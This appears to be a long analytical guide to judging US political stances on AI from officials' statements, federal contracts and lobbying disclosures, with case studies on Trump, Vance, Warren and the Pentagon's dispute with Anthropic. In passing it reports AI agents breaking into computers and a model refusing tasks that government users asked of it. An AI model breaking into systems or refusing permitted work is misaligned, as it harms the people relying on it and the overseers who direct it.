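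At a bitcoin conference in Nashville on 27 July 2024, Donald Trump promised to make the United States the "crypto capital of the planet", to keep the government's bitcoin instead of selling it, and to fire Gary Gensler, the financial regulator whom the industry blamed for a string of lawsuits. He also reversed his old objection that bitcoin threatened the dollar, telling the crowd that the threat came from the government's behaviour.

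The Nashville audience was very friendly, and the industry was spending heavily on that year's elections. A change of audience would be enough to explain what Trump said there, but he also kept his promises after the election, when he no longer needed that crowd's votes. He signed an order in January 2025 to promote digital assets and another in March to set up a bitcoin reserve. Between the two orders, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator that Gensler had led, dropped its case against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange. In July Trump signed the GENIUS Act, a federal law on stablecoins, which are tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar.

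On PolitiFact's scale this is a Full Flop. Trump's stance on bitcoin changed beyond reasonable doubt, but we can't tell from his statements whether he learned something new about it or changed his beliefs. By 2025 he also had money of his own in the industry. He had licensed his image for digital trading cards, a crypto product, in December 2022. He and his sons began promoting a crypto business, World Liberty Financial, in the late summer of 2024, and a token with his name on it went on sale three days before his inauguration.

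### Vance and the large technology firms

JD Vance's case is harder to interpret, though his 2025 speech in Paris can easily be read as a change of mind. As a senator, he wanted the government to reduce the power of the largest technology firms. In February 2024 he wrote that it was time to break up Google, and he praised Lina Khan, the Biden appointee whose agency was suing Amazon and Meta. On 11 February 2025, three weeks into his vice-presidency, he told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and warned foreign governments against putting more pressure on American technology companies.

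The argument that Vance was consistent rests on what he had said about AI before he became vice president. At a Senate hearing on 11 July 2024, he said that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe the dangers of AI and ask for rules, and he worried that such rules would protect the companies already ahead. In Paris he made nearly the same point, saying that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, people should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Two weeks before Paris, he had also said in a television interview that big technology firms had too much power and were on notice. If that is his view, breaking up Google and refusing to regulate AI are both ways to stop a few firms from controlling the market.

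The date of the hearing matters a good deal. It took place four days before Trump chose Vance as his running mate, so the office cannot have given him the view. (He was already a leading contender, and had some reason to watch his words.)

The warning to foreign governments does not fit this account well. European rules on competition and online content fall most heavily on companies such as Google and Meta, and someone who mainly wanted to weaken incumbents might have welcomed at least the competition rules. Vance's defenders can answer that an American vice-president will object to foreign regulation of American firms whatever he thinks of those firms at home. That is plausible, but it attributes the warning to his new role. He now speaks for the president and not just for himself, as he did in the Senate, and that can change what he says as much as a new audience can.

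Vance probably deserves a No Flip on AI safety rules and a Half Flip on the power of the largest firms. His May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat supports the No Flip rating. Vance said that AI worried him in some respects, but that he did not know whether the United States could pause if China did not. The interview gave him more room to express doubt than he had in Paris, but he still did not call for rules.

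In November 2026, Vance said that the government had to "be prepared for everything". He was responding to concerns about outages that had hit email, air travel and banking, which the administration maintained were not a cyberattack. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes the remark in coverage of rogue AI. A keyword search for Vance on AI risk would therefore find it, but a careful coder would exclude it.

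### Trump and the AI "hoax"

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. On Sunday, at his golf course in Ireland, Trump blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, as Duster (2026) reported in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*. He went much further in posts on Truth Social on Monday.

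Most accounts shortened Trump's original wording. In the post that Stan (2026) links to in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that could bankrupt them. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) gives his list of what he considered a hoax: AI taking over the world, "destroying Humanity, and all other things bad". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) counted six posts that day. In another, he named only the takeover of the world and robots marching into cities.

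If Trump meant "all other things bad" literally, he denied both the most extreme danger and that AI agents break into computers, which they had recently done. His other posts suggest he added the phrase for emphasis and was denying only the most extreme danger. ABC News notes that on the same day he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, so he apparently thought there was something bad to stop.

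Trump repeated the claim that day in a call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who answered on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone, Trump told the crowd that "the robots will not be taking over". Thousands of executives, investors and founders were in the hall, according to Basu (2026) in *I am the Hoax Buster*. On 25 September, Trump was still asking people to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Gold (2026) in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

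Four days later, Trump and six firms signed the Joint Commitment. Outside the West Wing, he told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He said that a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. He called the agreement "almost like a constitution" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*).

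His statements fifteen days apart conflict on a narrow point. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and on 29 September he said that the companies had to control themselves. He opposed federal rules on both dates, although the agreement left room for later laws. Nothing in the agreement required him to change his view on whether AI could destroy humanity.

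A larger change in the opposite direction had happened before the posts. In April 2026 Maria Bartiromo of Fox Business, who had also conducted the 2024 interview, asked Trump whether the government should have safeguards on AI, such as a "kill switch". Reuters' *Trump backs government AI safeguards in banking system, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes his answer, "There should be." This would be weak evidence on its own, because he was briefly agreeing with Bartiromo's phrase in an interview that began with a naval blockade, as the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks with Maria Bartiromo on Her Fox Business Show* (2026) shows. But on 29 July, when reporters asked about break-ins by OpenAI's agents, he said "we're looking at controls" and added that America had to lead. Sen (2026), in *Trump Considers AI Controls After OpenAI Breach*, reports that he thought regulation might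 be necessary if officials handled it cautiously.

| Date and setting in 2026 | Can AI do serious harm? | Should the government impose safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April, television interview | It could "probably" undermine confidence in banks | Yes |
| 29 July, Oval Office | No clear answer | Perhaps, with caution |
| 14 September, Truth Social | No, the fears are a hoax | No, a strong president is enough |
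| 29 September, outside the West Wing | No clear answer | Not now, since the firms will police themselves |

The last column shows a move away from government safeguards between late July and mid-September, then a small move back toward them. An account that begins with the hoax posts covers only the move back, which readers may mistake for a conversion to safety. Basu argues that Trump had been an accelerationist, someone who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, from the start. That fits his constant talk of growth and of staying ahead of China, but it fits poorly with what he said in April and July. PolitiFact's scale has no rating for a politician who changes position twice, though Half Flip comes closest.

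Political risk gives some help in deciding which statements to believe. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Calling that fear a hoax seven weeks before the midterm elections was risky, which makes the posts better evidence of Trump's own view than his gentler remarks at the end of the month. The argument has limits, since he may not have believed the polls, the crowd in Los Angeles was hardly hostile, and the signing was also politically risky. In another poll, which Basu cites in a later article, 74% of Americans said they did not trust AI executives, and Trump had just stood beside several of them.

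### Warren and ChatGPT

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and long-standing critic of large technology companies, also seems at first to have reversed herself. Early in 2026 she said she "might as well" stop a random person in the street as ask a chatbot a question. She later said she used ChatGPT to gather information and that it could beat an ordinary Google search. Gizmodo's *Elizabeth Warren Finally Used ChatGPT* treats this as a retreat and puts her among politicians who have "decided to surrender the moment".

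Warren changed her mind about whether ChatGPT gives useful answers. Her stance towards OpenAI depends on other questions, such as whether the law should restrain the company and who should pay when its models do damage. She can find the product useful and still want stricter rules for the company, and Gizmodo concedes that she has not given up on regulation.

Warren's colleague Chris Murphy was blunter about separating use from approval: "I use it, despite the fact that I think it's going to destroy us." The simplest rule for coding such remarks is to record views on the product's quality separately from views on how the firm should be treated. To show that Warren had moved towards support, a researcher would need a vote, a bill or a statement about the firms themselves. Gizmodo's complaint reflects a real worry that a senator who relies on a tool may become slower to restrict it, but Warren's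 future votes will show whether that happens.

### Are words cheap?

A sceptic could say that officials' statements are the least reliable evidence available, because politicians can say anything. Trump, for example, went from mocking AI safety to signing safety commitments in fifteen days. On this view, researchers would save time by ignoring the statements and studying the money and the rules.

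A leader's statements matter partly because allies have to respond to them. Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed Trump within a day of the hoax posts, according to Stan. Johnson's support mattered because a Speaker largely decides which bills the House votes on. By 29 September, though, Johnson was in the White House with the executives as Trump announced the new agreement. The commitment to a dismissive line in the September posts lasted about two weeks, which is too short to base a forecast on.

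The effect on agencies may be stronger. Civil servants and political appointees listen to the president to guess which projects he will protect, and they can speed up or slow down their work long before an order arrives. A radio report carried by WLRN (2026) describes a possible example from spring 2026. After Anthropic's warning about Mythos, officials used words like "safety" for the first time, Trump said on television that there should be regulations, and the administration debated what to do. The statements and the policy work changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell which prompted the other. To show that a statement had its own effect, a researcher would look for an agency that changed its plans after the president spoke but before it received any instructions, and for an email that gives his remark as the reason.

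Threats work on legislators in a similar way. Before the midterms, Trump said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella suggests that Trump may have to reconsider on AI, where both parties want legislation. Even so, he has influenced how Democrats draft an AI bill for 2027 without vetoing anything, because they have to decide whether to write one he might sign or seek the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

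An official can also take a position in a way that exposes him to more blame if it turns out badly. Basu (2026), in *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*, argues that since the agreement neither Trump nor the companies can plausibly deny responsibility if things go wrong. Trump signed it alongside the six firms, when he could have let them sign alone and praised them, and he told reporters that he had signed as president. He would now partly have to answer for a disaster at any of the six.

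## Checking contracts and purchases

A purchase costs a government money, so it is usually better evidence of its stance than praise. But many sums in AI announcements are not amounts spent. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of War) signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The $800 million total is the most it could spend under the agreements. According to the Pentagon's notice, it committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about 1% of the maximum for that agreement.

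### Ceilings, discounts and pilots

A contract ceiling is the most a government may spend under a contract. The money it has legally committed is an obligation, and the money it has paid out is an outlay. Officials usually add obligations in stages, each with its own date, and those are the dates to put in a timeline. A high ceiling still means that officials wanted the option of buying that much, but they can let it lapse without telling anyone.

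A discount is even weaker evidence of a purchase. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the rest of the federal government, runs a programme called OneGov that sets one price for all agencies. Agencies spend nothing until they place an order. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports GSA's figure of nearly $1.7 billion in savings from OneGov, of which $1.4 billion came from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees, or about $400 per employee. GSA presumably measured the savings against list prices, which many agencies would never have paid, so it could report large savings even if agencies spent almost nothing.

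A pilot is a trial with a few users and an end date. For example, Utah gave Anthropic's programming tool to 34 developers in ten state agencies, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026). By the end of the four-week pilot, 71% reported saving at least 20 hours. Utah could have stopped there and lost very little. An agency depends on a product when it can't stop using it without losing work or paying heavily for a replacement. The number of users is a poor guide to whether an agency is dependent. Some agreements involve no purchase, such as the memoranda Britain has signed with AI firms.

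### Where to search, and what is missing

The main public database is USAspending.gov, which lists the obligated, paid and potential amounts for each federal contract. SAM.gov has contract notices and award data, and the Pentagon publishes a daily list of its larger contracts. The 2025 defence deals were "other transaction agreements", flexible arrangements for prototypes that fall outside the normal purchasing rules, so an ordinary contract search can miss them.

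The larger gap is that purchase records list the company that was paid, which may not be the one that built the model. When an agency buys Anthropic's model, Claude, through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the record lists Amazon, Google or a reseller. When a defence contractor builds Claude into its own product, the record lists the contractor. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used a version for national security users through partners' platforms since March 2025. Anthropic's own Pentagon agreement came in July 2025. A researcher who searched only for payments to Anthropic would therefore date the relationship about a year late.

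Classified contracts don't appear in these databases, and the Pentagon's unclassified data appears only after a delay of about 90 days. Free access also leaves no payment to find. In 2026, for example, Anthropic gave government partners access to Mythos and put resources into securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

Searches for product names and resellers fill some of these gaps. For Anthropic, the best source is the company's lawsuit, which forced the government to hand over internal emails and memos that a spending database would not contain.

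### How the Pentagon turned on a supplier

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon trusted Anthropic. It had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and had accepted terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

The dispute began that autumn, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term. Anthropic was the one supplier resisting the demand in public.

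On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can shut it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

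Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, knew of only one earlier public use of the designation laws, in September 2025.

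Agencies reacted within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform that day, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP", citing the president's order. In a record of stances, these cut-offs should count as one decision by Trump, since they are almost no evidence of what each agency thought of Anthropic.

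The speed of each cut-off is more informative. Civilian offices could drop Claude in a day or a week. Trump wrote "We don't need it", but in the same post he gave the Pentagon and similar departments six months, and on 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day limit. Some of that time may reflect how slowly military computing changes, but the longer deadline still suggests that the Pentagon depended on Claude more than most civilian offices did.

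On 2 March Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, signed a memo that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally approved the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and OpenAI had already announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

### Two rulings that seem to contradict each other

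Hegseth had designated Anthropic twice, under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the laws were separate authorities. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her, but on 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military supplies during a war.

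On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, CBS News reported in *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. On 25 September, the appeals court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

| | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
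| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252 | A 2018 supply-chain law, 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Other measures under review | Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful |

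The rulings can coexist because each concerns a different designation, made under a law that defines the danger differently. The defence law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The 2018 law refers to "any person" and covers manipulation more broadly, so a company could fall under it without meeting the narrower definition. Lin's court also sits under a different appeals court, so the Washington judges could not overrule her.

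The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while civilian agencies can buy it. Lin never required anyone to buy Claude, and she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Contractors can also do unrelated business with Anthropic, although some may decide it isn't worth the trouble. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

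The rulings disagree on motive, which matters most for explaining the shift. Lin relied on timing and on the officials' own words, including Hegseth's complaint about "a master class in arrogance". The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech, but Lin concluded that officials were willing to make a deal quietly after punishing the company in public. The appeals court majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a term it saw as essential, not over Anthropic's support for AI regulation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. In their April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints, the same judges had already traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal.

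The explanations seem to fit different measures. The contract dispute is enough to explain why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why a housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing even non-military business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed that order. A wish to make an example of the company explains these wider measures better.

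The September ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The case was still open in November, so any record of the Pentagon's designation should describe it as lawful for now.

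### The end of the one-dollar offers

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both made nearly free offers to the federal government through OneGov. OpenAI charged $1 per agency for a year of ChatGPT. Anthropic also charged $1, which FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) describes as a price per user. Google later charged $0.47 per agency for its Gemini models. An agency's decision to accept one of these offers is almost no evidence of how much it valued the product, because it paid so little.

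OpenAI's replacement deal, announced on 10 September 2026, charges agencies for use, with half off the price of tokens, the small chunks of text that AI firms bill by. OpenAI waived a monthly licence fee of $15 per user and requires no minimum spend. The deal runs until the end of 2028 and also covers state, local and tribal governments. According to Will, OpenAI says that over 1 million government employees already have access to ChatGPT and that the deal extends access to about 23 million people. Access overstates use, since some of these people will never use ChatGPT.

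On 27 October GSA announced a similar deal with Anthropic, with a 40% discount and no minimum purchase. Eight months earlier, when GSA suspended Anthropic's models, it said it "stands with the President". Lin's ruling stopped GSA from enforcing the ban but didn't require it to negotiate a new discount, so the October deal is good evidence that GSA wanted Anthropic as a supplier again. It doesn't show that the administration as a whole had forgiven the company, because the Pentagon was still defending its designation in court.

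Anthropic reported alongside the deal that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude, that weekly users of Claude for Government have grown about eightfold since February, and that use across federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. The company gives no starting numbers, so an eightfold rise could mean 8,000 users or 800,000. Agencies began blocking Claude on 27 February, so a starting count from the last days of that month would be unusually low and could exaggerate the growth. The figures make it likely that use grew after the ban, but they don't show how much anybody spent, and agencies paid almost nothing for much of this period.

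The company's estimate that the discounts will save the government $1 billion should be treated with the same caution, because it depends on purchases that the deal doesn't commit agencies to make. If the whole saving comes from the 40% discount, agencies would have to use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list prices and pay $1.5 billion for it.

### What an agency pays

An invented agency shows how the pricing works. It has 2,000 users, and its supplier's list price averages $5 per million tokens. Under a usage-based deal, the yearly bill is:

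bill = millions of tokens × list price × (1 − discount)

In a year of light use, each user consumes 1 million tokens a month, or 24 billion tokens a year across the agency. In a busier year, staff use AI agents that work through long tasks on their own, and consumption rises tenfold. The last row of the table assumes twentyfold growth. The example assumes a flat fee of $15 per user per month for unlimited use, or $360,000 a year for the agency.

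| Tokens per year | List price | 40% discount | 50% discount | Flat fee | One-dollar offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 billion | $120,000 | $72,000 | $60,000 | $360,000 | $1 |
| 240 billion | $1,200,000 | $720,000 | $600,000 | $360,000 | $1 |
| 480 billion | $2,400,000 | $1,440,000 | $1,200,000 | $360,000 | $1 |

Paying by the token is much cheaper for the agency if use is light. The flat fee becomes cheaper above 120 billion tokens if the token price is discounted by 40%, or above 144 billion if it is discounted by 50%. Usage-based bills are harder to predict, however. FedScoop quotes an analyst at the research firm Forrester who warns that a small group of heavy users can account for much of the cost.

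A larger discount can still leave an agency paying a higher price. An agency pays $3 per million tokens if a firm takes 40% off a $5 price, but $3.50 if a competitor takes 50% off a $7 price. The models may also need different numbers of tokens for the same task, so the cost per finished task is the figure to compare.

The move from $1 to a real price can reveal dependence. Suppose the agency spent its one-dollar year building Claude into its casework, and now uses 240 billion tokens a year for $720,000. A competitor offers the same service for $500,000, but switching would cost $900,000 in new software, security approval and retraining. The agency stays because switching would save only $660,000 over three years. Over that period, leaving would save money only if the supplier raised its annual bill above $800,000. Before the agency built anything, it would have had no reason to pay more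 than $500,000, so the one-dollar year has given the supplier up to $300,000 a year of extra pricing power.

Agencies now have to deal with what FedScoop calls "dependency on promotional pricing". The firms need not have planned this, since cheap trials are common in software, and agencies learned a lot from them at little cost. Several firms made nearly free offers at the same time, so a careful agency could try more than one and avoid relying on any. The February cut-offs suggest that chatbots are fairly easy to replace. Claude was gone from the Treasury's systems within a week, and one of Anthropic's partners moved a Food and Drug Administration contract to a competing model. But trade associations told Lin's court that contractors who had built Claude into their products faced frozen partnerships and work in disarray.

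### Does a big customer go easy on its supplier?

The Pentagon treated Anthropic more harshly than any other department did, even though Claude was in the Pentagon's classified systems and hard to remove. People who worry about government purchases of AI often argue that a dependent government will go easy on its supplier, because an official whose staff rely on a model has a reason to oppose any rule that might take it away. On that argument, the Pentagon should have been among the gentlest parts of the government towards Anthropic.

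The Pentagon's reliance on Claude seems to have made its officials more anxious. The appeals majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Writing for the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty when a supplier it relies on keeps control over lawful uses.

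Lin found little support for these fears. Anthropic can't see, alter or switch off Claude once the Pentagon has installed it, and one refusal the government cited involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version. The appeals majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. This is consistent with Lin's finding, because a model can refuse a task without anyone at Anthropic intervening. The Pentagon can test for such refusals before it installs a model, so they are more a reason to buy carefully than a sign of sabotage.

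Purchasing gave the Pentagon some leverage. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions to win a place on GenAI.mil. But it kept the last two, and a contract worth at most $200 million over two years was probably too small to make it give them up. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government therefore had more power over the company by threatening its business with other customers, which Lin ruled unlawful, than by withholding the Pentagon money it could lawfully withhold.

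A government can also use leverage to make AI less restricted. Most advocates of using public purchasing to control AI firms want buyers to demand more safety testing, but Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove limits it considered necessary for safety. The designation severely constrained Anthropic, but it was not a step towards safety regulation.

The Pentagon's case is a poor test of leniency in one respect, because the Pentagon does not write the general rules for AI firms. A better test would be a body that both uses a firm's models and regulates it. The NSA is one candidate. Lin cited news reports that it was deploying Mythos in April 2026. Its director decides which models Trump's June order covers. No public evidence shows that the NSA has favoured Anthropic, but its decisions are classified. The administration as a whole was hardly lenient while agencies were adopting Mythos. FedScoop's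 *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that the administration restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June and lifted the limits weeks later.

California is easier to watch. In June 2026, with the Pentagon's designation still in force, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration entered a partnership with Anthropic. *Newsom bets California government on Anthropic AI* (Chakraborty, 2026) presents it as the latest step in his effort to make the state a testing ground for AI in government. Newsom had signed SB 53 well before then, so the partnership can't explain the law's light requirements, but it could still affect enforcement. The state's attorney general, whom voters elect separately, brings cases under SB 53, which gives some protection if a governor wants to spare a supplier. A researcher could compare how quickly the state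 responds to late incident reports from Anthropic and from a firm it buys nothing from. Purchase orders would show whether the partnership had grown beyond a trial, and how hard it would be for the governor who succeeds Newsom in January 2027 to end it.

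## Tracing lobbying and private access to decision-makers

A White House plan for a body to oversee AI firms stalled in September 2026 before it cost anything, so spending records can't explain why. To explain a change like that, a researcher needs to know who spoke to the officials in charge, when, and what they asked for. American disclosure law covers paid lobbyists fairly well but hardly covers the heads of companies, who seem to have had the most important conversations in 2026.

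### What lobbyists have to disclose

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists to register with Congress and file a report every quarter. Each report names the client and the lobbyists, describes the issues, lists the chambers and agencies they contacted, and gives the amount of money to the nearest $10,000. It doesn't have to name the officials, date the meetings or say which side the client took, so a filing on "legislation related to artificial intelligence" could describe lobbying for or against a safety law.

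The act also defines a lobbyist narrowly. A person who contacts officials for a client counts only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend on that client's work over three months. A chief executive who speaks to the president a few times a year falls well below that threshold. A strategist who plans a campaign but leaves contact with officials to others doesn't count either.

Conversations with the US president are the hardest to trace. British ministers have to publish lists of their outside meetings, but the Trump administration has not released visitor logs, and these would not include phone calls. The public can't request a president's records until five years after he leaves office, which for Trump means 2034. Until then, most of the evidence comes from officials who talk to reporters, and those who lost an internal argument have more reason to talk about it.

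### Counting AI lobbyists

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counts federal AI lobbyists from 2020 to 2025. Its publisher, Public Citizen, is a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation. A person counts as an AI lobbyist for a given year if they had a House disclosure filing that year mentioning AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. About 90% of those counted in 2025 had a filing that mentioned AI itself.

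| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Their share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% | |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 | 237% |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% |
| Lobbyists who reported data centres | 68 | 406 | 497% |

The pairs count the same person once for each client, so they capture busier lobbyists as well as new ones. The average AI lobbyist had about 1.3 AI clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairs in 2025. (The web page of the study gives the growth in data-centre lobbyists as 449%, but the PDF of Tanglis and O’Grady has 497%, which matches the counts.)

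The search missed some lobbying. As the study acknowledges, someone who wrote "energy infrastructure" may have been working on data centres. The count also overstates AI lobbying, because a hospital lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as someone who worked only on AI. The number of federal lobbyists who reported AI rose by more than 2,200 between 2022 and 2025, while the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only about 1,000, so many of the new AI lobbyists were probably existing lobbyists who added AI to their reports.

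None of these numbers measures influence. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51, more than Google's 45. Nvidia had 28, near the bottom of the study's list of the 31 largest clients, and OpenAI and Anthropic weren't on the list. Yet few people who followed AI policy in 2026 would say Intuit had more influence on it than those three companies.

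Tanglis and O'Grady go beyond their data in writing that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Lobbyists also gather because Congress is considering a bill, so the threat of regulation may have caused much of the lobbying. Some of the lobbying cancels out because clients want different things. In 2025, when the count peaked, Congress twice refused to override state AI laws, although much of the industry wanted it to. A better test would be to take one provision, find out who lobbied for and against it, and check what happened to its text.

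### Favours, information and help

The most familiar of several scholarly accounts of lobbying is exchange, in which a company offers an official campaign money, a promise of jobs or a future career in return for a policy. However, *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) pointed out that companies give tiny sums compared with the value of the policies at stake. If policies were for sale, firms should be bidding far more. The bargain is also hard to enforce, because neither side can take the other to court.

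The persuasion account treats lobbyists as people who know things that officials don't. A frontier AI firm knows what its unreleased model can do and how long a test would take. An official knows that the firm has a stake in what she believes, so she has to decide how much to discount its claims. She may give more weight to a claim that a rival firm could easily disprove, or to one that hurts the firm making it.

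Neither account easily explains why lobbyists spend much of their time with politicians who already agree with them. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as help. In its model, a legislator cares about several issues but has limited time and staff. A lobbyist who shares one of those interests supplies analysis, political intelligence and draft text. The legislator's goals stay the same, but she gets more done on that issue.

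Suppose a senator who favours testing AI models has 100 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on testing. A firm that also wants testing gives her a draft bill, answers to the likely objections and a list of undecided colleagues, which would have taken her staff 30 hours to prepare. Testing now gets 40 hours' worth of work. She might then move five of her staff's hours to farm policy, and testing would still get 35. The firm has changed what the Senate is likely to do without buying her vote or changing her mind.

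Free staff work from lobbyists is sometimes harmless, but senators whose allies have no money don't get it, so over time issues with wealthy backers move faster. Such help also makes the paper trail harder to interpret. When a bill closely follows a company's request, the cause could be an exchange of favours, a persuasive argument or free drafting. To show an exchange, a researcher would need to find an official who acted against her earlier position soon after a gift or offer. Persuasion should change the reasons an official gives, and free drafting should leave the lobbyist's sentences in her drafts.

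### What access is worth

Political donations can help people get meetings with decision-makers, even when they don't change policy. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested the effect on access with a randomised experiment. A liberal advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet local members who had donated to political campaigns. The group told roughly a third of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents. The member of Congress or chief of staff was available in 12.5% of the offices that knew about the donations, compared with 2.4% of the others. With other senior staff included, the figures were 18.8% and 5.5%.

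Because offices were chosen at random to be told that the visitors were donors, the difference must come from the word "donor" or from luck. There were few meetings with the most senior people (about eight against three). The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes. The visitors were also ordinary donors, whereas a company head who employs thousands of people in a district would probably get a meeting without donating.

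Clients also pay for access through the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the industries it deals with. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyist brought in immediately fell by 24% and stayed down. The drop was larger if the senator had been senior or sat on powerful committees. The lobbyist still knew how the Senate worked, so the lost revenue is a fair estimate of what clients had been paying for the connection, though that may have been more than it was worth.

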